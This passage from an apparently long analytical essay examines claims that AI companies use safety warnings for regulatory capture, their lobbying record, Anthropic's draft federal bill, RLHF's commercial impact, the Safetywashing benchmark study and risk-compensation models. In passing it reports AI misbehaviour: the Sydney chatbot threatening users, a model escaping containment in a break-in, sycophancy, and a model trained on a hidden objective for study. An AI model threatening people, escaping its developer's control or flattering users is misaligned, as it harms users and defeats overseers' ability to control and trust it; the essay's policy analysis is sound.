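Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and does fear extinction, also accuses the companies of distraction. He told the Associated Press that their talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will", meaning public demand for action. Shoker wants less talk of extinction, while Kokotajlo wants more action to prevent it, so new limits on military AI might satisfy only her.

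### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". LeCun had said much the same as Sacks in 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. In 2025 he added that people were spreading fear so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". The accusation has four steps:

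1. Safety rules cost money to follow, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.
2. Warnings of catastrophe make such rules more likely.
3. The rules hurt a company's rivals more than they hurt the company.
4. The company issues the warnings in order to get the rules.

The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Its best example is Philip Morris, which had about half of the American cigarette market and lobbied for a law restricting cigarette marketing, which newer brands needed more than it did. However, public health groups also campaigned for the law, which gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes for the first time.

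The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of this kind in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists supply a respectable public reason for the ban, and the bootleggers can quietly help the politicians who vote for it, without the two groups ever meeting. The bootleggers can profit from the ban even if the Baptists are sincere and right about drink.

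Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers both want the ban, but only the Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers once it is in force. The details of a law are therefore a better guide to who benefits from it than the speeches in its favour. In AI, one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

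The anxiety comes largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Many are Chinese, they are cheaper to use, and Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that they were just over four months behind the best closed American models. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned Washington about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Export limits burden Chinese rivals and do OpenAI little harm, so the third step of the capture argument is fairly easy to defend here. It is harder to defend for safety laws, because they also bind the companies that ask for them.

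The accusers also have interests. Sacks is a technology investor who served an administration opposed to new AI rules, and LeCun made both remarks while working for Meta, which released open-weight models.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander replied to all three accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He calls them "clearly false" and argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

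His main evidence on outside experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, in December 2024, and after removing people invited by mistake AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives these figures:

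| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10% (5% in 2023), mean 18.3% |
| Researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 51% |
| Researchers who put it at 25% or more | 26% |
| Want more AI safety research | 72% |
| Would be most optimistic if AI advanced faster / at its current speed / more slowly | 34% / 29% / 34% |
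| Substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information | 83% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |

People who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using figures from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and very few people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

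Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how an earlier round framed its questions, and wording does affect the answers. In the latest round, researchers thought machines would probably do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that automating every occupation would take until 2098. Their estimates of extinction may be just as sensitive to wording. The 10% figure is best treated as a sign that many researchers take the risk seriously, which is enough to support Alexander's argument that companies did not invent it.

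The survey does not quite support his stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people in the companies. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are under-represented, and the published figures don't compare the two groups. Many researchers share the companies' fear, but they don't give it the same priority as executives do in their speeches. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys don't conflict, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, but they give the distraction accusation a little support.

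Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google until he left in 2023 to speak about the danger, but neither has had an AI product to sell since then.

Alexander's evidence on the company leaders is strong. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.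 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later gave $10 million to safety research. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

These statements disprove the claim that executives invented the danger to sell products. Present warnings may still serve a commercial purpose, because a person can hold a belief for years and then repeat it more often, or at more convenient times, once it becomes profitable. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems, and launched xAI a few months later. Altman's 2015 statement also called for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", an idea that critics now call capture. Before he had a company of his own to favour, he seems to have sincerely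 feared the technology and also wanted rules that helped the right developers.

Warnings have become risky for the companies, which supports the argument that the plots would be stupid. According to thezvi, eight states are asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A company that only wanted to impress customers would be unlikely to choose a message that encourages governments to shut it down. In 2023, however, the same warnings did very little harm to the people who made them, and companies do sometimes adopt strategies that turn out badly. The argument also works only against a deliberate plan, which Serazio's version doesn't require, since a warning can advertise a product whatever the speaker intended.

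### What the companies have lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence than speeches because a company has to say which clauses it wants changed. The table compares each company's position with the bill or law under discussion at the time. Support for a new safety bill counts as seeking a stricter rule.

| Measure | Sought a stricter rule | Sought a weaker rule | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
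| EU AI Act, from 2022 | None of the large American developers | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which wanted general-purpose models kept out of the high-risk category | Under the companies' version, businesses that use the models for risky purposes |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Musk, who owns xAI | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave the amended bill cautious approval | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train |
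| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Mainly the largest developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | None before it passed; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the softened law | Clark of Anthropic criticised its breadth and fines | The largest developers |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic, which opposed the ban | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported it; OpenAI separately sought relief from state laws | People who would lose the protection of state law |

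The companies sought a version of the EU's AI Act that would have shifted costs from them to their customers. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, TIME reported in 2023. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that put a model to a risky use, such as screening job applicants, though many of those businesses are far smaller than Google. The final law places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for makers of the most powerful ones. The EU issued a voluntary code for meeting these duties in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

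SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred, and legislators weakened the bill by accepting some of its changes before Anthropic cautiously approved it. Anthropic supported SB 53 more clearly. Besides disclosure, that law requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that the law was meant to spare smaller companies, so Anthropic's support for it is poor evidence for Sacks's claim that the company wants to crush start-ups. The Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic backs rules it already meets has some merit here, since complying probably cost Anthropic less than it cost large rivals that had published less.

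New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when legislators passed it in June 2025. Clark worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies, and its sponsors replied that the bill covered only the largest ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that the most capable models should require a government licence, and this proposal best fits the accusation of regulatory capture. Licences can keep newcomers out, although he said that small companies should be exempt. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If licensing was part of a plan to shut out rivals, OpenAI abandoned that plan when the government became less interested in regulation.

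The companies have also disagreed over pre-emption, which would let federal law override state law. Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls it the industry's "long-standing ask". Amodei argued publicly in 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The AI industry's political donations have also gone to opposing sides, so its members can't all have been using fear to win regulation. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into politics, then took back $25 million before the midterm elections.

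Anthropic also lobbies for ordinary commercial reasons. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It has spent at least $90,000 in California promoting policies that favour data centres.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill on AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out its main terms. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish what they found and submit to regular checks by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed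 in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft bill Anthropic pitched would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

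The draft puts Anthropic's proposals from June 2026 into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), those proposals covered developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so the bill would do little to keep out start-ups.

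Critics had a better case that the bill was too weak. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected many of their comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and praised its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that summer, because the draft gave the government much less power to write new rules or to shut down a model in an emergency. He wanted the government to license auditors, since otherwise they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

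Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued that the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It appeared to remove the states' power to suspend a dangerous model, while directing federal judges to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and Bores thought the bill fell short of them.

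Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi quotes. He called it a basis for discussion and said it left out some of what the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that a demanding court test would guard against political abuse of the power to halt a model. He also said the bill would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and would require companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. According to Cimino, Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut a model down, and was still considering how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

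Mowshowitz accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement, but replied that the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered nothing under the bill because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. That goes too far, since Cimino says companies would have to report such an escape, and the test for blocking a model is the risk it poses, not the damage it has already done. But the government would struggle to prove in court that a model that had just broken into one company was about to cause a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz is right that the power might never be used in time.

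The bill may be weak because Anthropic was protecting its profits, or because it feared giving this power to a hostile administration. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought that even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers for this reason. Distrust of the president explains the limits on the Commerce Department fairly well, but not why the draft would also have reduced the powers of the states, which could have acted without him. Commercial interest explains that better, although Anthropic's promise to revise the text makes this explanation less certain.

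The bill also offers a test of the distraction accusation. Mother Jones observes that the bill's three categories of risk leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud. This would matter most if the bill also stopped states from dealing with those harms. Cimino says that states could still legislate to protect children and apply their liability law, so the bill would leave much of the work on those harms to the states rather than forbid it.

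### Influence through experts and research

Companies can influence policy without asking for a particular law. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. These fears match the lobbying record better than Sacks's theory does, because companies have asked for weaker rules far more often than for rules that would exclude small rivals.

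Agenda-setting was the most commonly mentioned means of influence, coming up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen interviewees mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information that policymakers receive. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and funding for research independent of industry. Their study records what a small group of experts believed, so it can't show how often these methods succeeded.

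Such influence could occur in research papers on governance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential paper, proposed standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most powerful models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who supports open-source development, replied that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. The company staff had good reason to take part, since they knew things about the newest models that few outsiders did, but they also worked for firms that the proposed rules would govern.

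A co-author who works for an AI company may influence a paper without distorting anything, by leaving out remedies that the company would never accept, such as a ban on training larger models. Readers will not notice what is missing. Miles Brundage, one of the OpenAI authors, left the company in 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased.

A review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared drug and device studies and found that those sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than others did. Researchers could do the same for AI governance by taking papers on a single question, such as who should choose a company's auditors, and checking whether those with company co-authors recommend weaker rules than those without.

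## Safety research that also makes AI more capable or easier to sell

AI companies can benefit from governance research by influencing which rules researchers recommend. They can benefit from technical safety research more directly, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult people is also a better product. Critics therefore say that some alignment research is really product development. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it to turn language models into commercial chatbots.

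### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model only continues text. If a user asks it for a soup recipe, it may reply with requests for other recipes, because such requests often appear together on web pages. OpenAI's researchers turned models like this into assistants in three steps:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
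2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train another model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual formula puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. When training the language model, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the score if the model strays too far from its earlier way of writing, because it may otherwise drift towards strange answers that the reward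 model overrates.

Alignment researchers wanted a method like this because people often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Nobody can easily write a formula for a backflip, for example. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do one by showing people about 900 pairs of short video clips and asking which clip in each pair looked better.

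Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI system was to train it to take actions that people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rated highly. He expected this to fail when people could no longer predict an action's consequences. He wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study those failures and test remedies, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

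The basic version was commercially valuable. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI had a business reason to use the technique. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, trained by a similar method. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

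### Whether alignment researchers sped up AI

Christiano accepts that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, but thinks it had little effect on the pace of AI development. He guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to speed AI up, though not among the top ten, and that it made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He argues that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He also thinks that other people, such as John Schulman, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano believes that Schulman's team built ChatGPT.

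He also doubts that holding the technique back would have made anyone safer. While AI systems remain clumsy, people underestimate them. When somebody makes them useful, investment rises sharply and progress speeds up, which leaves less time to react. Researchers call this build-up of unused potential an "overhang".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other leading developer he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind had used RLHF on its chatbot Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had also come from OpenAI, where he was on the safety team.

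Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT caught on mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users and made it easy to try, when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of that. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

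In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. Habryka thought Sydney showed what a company gets without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The experiments by Ouyang and colleagues are better evidence. Their raters preferred the RLHF model to a model of the same size that had learned only from examples, so RLHF did improve the product. The raters' preferences don't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF.

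Another commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have built RLHF anyway, his work did nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is a fair answer, but if he counts an early start on RLHF as a benefit to later safety research, he also has to count the earlier arrival of chatbots as a drawback.

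Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argued more broadly on LessWrong in 2026 that alignment researchers had described so much capability work as safety research that the distinction lost most of its meaning. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that people could give them more meaningful feedback. Some researchers there justified WebGPT, a model that searched the web, by saying that looking things up would make a model more honest, and ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code. Anthropic presented its first assistant as a laboratory for alignment. At all three companies, Ngo says, people who called themselves alignment researchers first made language models larger and then added RLHF, much as a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done.

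Ngo particularly distrusts the overhang argument. People have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would hold AI back later. If they speed up everything, no such shortage is left. He concludes that nobody should give great power to people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization". He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

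Some readers objected that the size of the harm matters, because many of the people Ngo criticises agree that speeding up AI is bad in itself but think the benefits of their work outweigh it. He therefore can't show that they failed by their own standards without estimating both the harm and the benefits. Others defended the overhang argument, saying that it concerns how long society has to prepare at each level of capability, and that a later start could shorten that time.

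Most of these estimates are guesses by people who took part in the events, and nobody has measured how much RLHF accelerated AI. Even so, all three leading companies adopted a technique that alignment researchers had developed, so commercial AI would probably have turned out at least slightly different without their work. Christiano and his critics disagree mostly about whether the difference was small.

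### The "Safetywashing" study of benchmarks

A company can also present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied how easily this could happen by testing whether more capable models automatically do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The models tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now long out of date, so the figures describe the models and benchmarks of 2024.

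They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark's results to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's score is its weighted total:

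capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score indicated a safer model.

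| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy on the same questions) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
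| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers often measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular errors. Scores on it have an 81.2% correlation with models' general capabilities, so a developer could expect a better score from training a larger model, without doing any work on honesty. MT-Bench, which is closely related to RLHF, has a similar problem because it rewards answers that people would prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models.

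Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose that one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always claims to be 60% sure, while another answers 90% correctly and always claims to be 80% sure. The less accurate model is perfectly calibrated. However, a common measure called the Brier score adds a term for inaccuracy to the calibration error:

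- Less accurate model: (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- More accurate model: (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

A lower Brier score is better, so the badly calibrated model gets the better score. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, which leaves out the inaccuracy term, had a correlation of 20.1%. A company could truthfully report that its new model had a better Brier score and give the false impression that the model was better calibrated.

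Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. They also found that Google DeepMind had misused a bias test, BBQ, by reporting results on one part of it as a safety measure. That part supplies the facts needed for the right answer, so it mostly tests comprehension, and the test's makers had included it only for comparison.

Several of the researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later led the MisAnthropic campaign. Hendrycks had also helped create some of the benchmarks, but one of his, ETHICS, was among those that tracked capability closely.

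### Why a correlated benchmark can still be useful

Scores on a test can rise with capability and still measure something important. If a medical chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more medicine, patients are safer. Ren and colleagues object to presenting this as an achievement of safety research when the company would have made the same gain by improving its product. They argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve, such as sycophancy, which was worse in the more capable models.

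Researchers can also properly use a benchmark that correlates highly with general capability by testing the same model before and after a safety technique. If the model's TruthfulQA score rises while its general capability stays the same, the technique probably made it more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say that people soon ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

The correlations may partly reflect differences between companies. Those that could afford the largest models could probably also afford more safety training, so safety and capability would rise together even if neither caused the other. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since one that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

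The study is also limited as evidence about RLHF because it measures whether capability improves safety scores, not whether safety research improves capability. To measure the latter, researchers would have to apply a safety technique to some models but not others, then compare the models' capabilities or sales.

In later studies of newer models, the connection between safety and capability looks less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2024 work, but uses benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. In the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and the paper's misalignment measure was −0.45 (−45% on Ren and colleagues' scale). With 40 models it shrank to −0.16, and among models from the same organisation it averaged −0.14. Models with similar capability scores had different safety scores depending on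 who had made them, which suggests that a developer's choices affect how safe its models are.

The result also depends on how researchers define safety. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight AI agents that operate phones, general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one measure of safety and 0.239 with another, which the researchers call conditional safety. An agent may do no harm simply because it can't operate the phone. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) found that the correlation between capability and persuasiveness ranged from −0.57 to 0.90, depending on the test. The −0.57 came from a test in which models had to argue for a false claim, which the more capable models refused to do more often.

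*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that the choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of models. On several of them, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. A company free to choose its tests could therefore find one that favours its latest model. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, which would make such selection easier to spot.

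### What companies' safety papers are about

If companies do safety research mainly because it improves their products, they should favour the topics that do so. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) assigns a single topic to each of 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

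| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
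| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback is the largest topic and has the clearest commercial value. It makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend someone and embarrass their makers. Delaney and colleagues name three business reasons for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They expected companies to have little reason to study safety by design, interactions between AI systems, or deliberately misaligned models, and suggested that governments or philanthropists might need to fund these topics.

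The counts only partly fit the critics' account. Interpretability came second with 19 papers, and a better understanding of a network's internal workings is much harder to sell than a more helpful chatbot. Anthropic has also published more work on deliberately misaligned models since the count ended. In one 2025 exercise, it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. However, the counts cover only published papers, and companies may not publish their most commercially useful safety work.

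Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI research at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

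Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, or products' legal liabilities. They argue that companies have financial reasons to avoid research that might make their products look dangerous. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for universities was only 6%. Academics may neglect the same subjects because they mostly lack the companies' data on how millions of people use chatbots.

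Research on a commercially useful topic can also be good for safety, and a company that makes money from safer products will probably put more effort into making them. But if companies choose topics by their commercial value, they may neglect other safety topics, and outside funders can do the most good by funding the ones companies have little reason to study.

### How developers can offset gains in safety

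Safety research that does not make AI more capable can still fail to reduce risk if developers respond to it by taking more risks. Economists call this offsetting behaviour or risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, so the safety rules had not reduced deaths. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more reckless.

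A simple model shows how offsetting could happen in AI. Suppose a developer chooses its system's capability, c, and the chance of disaster is c/s, where s is the state of safety knowledge. The chance of disaster then rises with capability and falls with knowledge. The developer gains c if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its average gain is c(1 − c/s).

When s is 1, the developer's average gain is highest at a capability of 0.5, where it is 0.25. At a capability of either 0.25 or 0.75, it is about 0.19. For any s, the average gain changes with capability c at a rate of 1 − 2c/s, which is zero when c = s/2. The developer stops there, so the chance of disaster is (s/2)/s, or 50%, however large s becomes. If researchers double s from 1 to 2, the developer doubles its system's capability from 0.5 to 1. Its average gain also doubles, but everyone else is in as much danger as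 before.

If c stays at 0.5 whatever safety researchers discover, perhaps because of a law or a shortage of chips, then raising s from 1 to 2 halves the chance of disaster, from 50% to 25%. Safety research helps most when development doesn't depend on it, provided that developers use what the researchers learn. So if critics are right that companies would build the same systems anyway, that is a good reason to do the research.

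The chance of disaster stays at 50% only under some assumptions. If technical limits keep capability below 0.8, safety research that raises s to 2 lowers the chance to 40%, because the developer would like a capability of 1 but has to stop at 0.8. If instead a disaster would also cost the developer 0.5, perhaps through lawsuits, the developer would choose c = (s − 0.5)/2. Raising s from 1 to 2 would then raise capability from 0.25 to 0.75 and the chance of disaster from 25% to 37.5%. Safety research makes a disaster more likely here because fear of the loss had been holding the developer back.

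Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues have published fuller models of the trade-off between safety and performance. They showed that discoveries that make safety cheaper can increase risk overall if competing developers respond by putting enough extra effort into performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager, models developers who divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. In this model, when all the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power reduces the danger only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. The one-developer example leaves out competition, which gives each developer a further reason to turn safer methods into faster progress.

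*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a regulator can stop developers from offsetting. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that divides its computing power between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). In the main scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. The regulator wants more computing power for safety and can take it from customers or from capability research.

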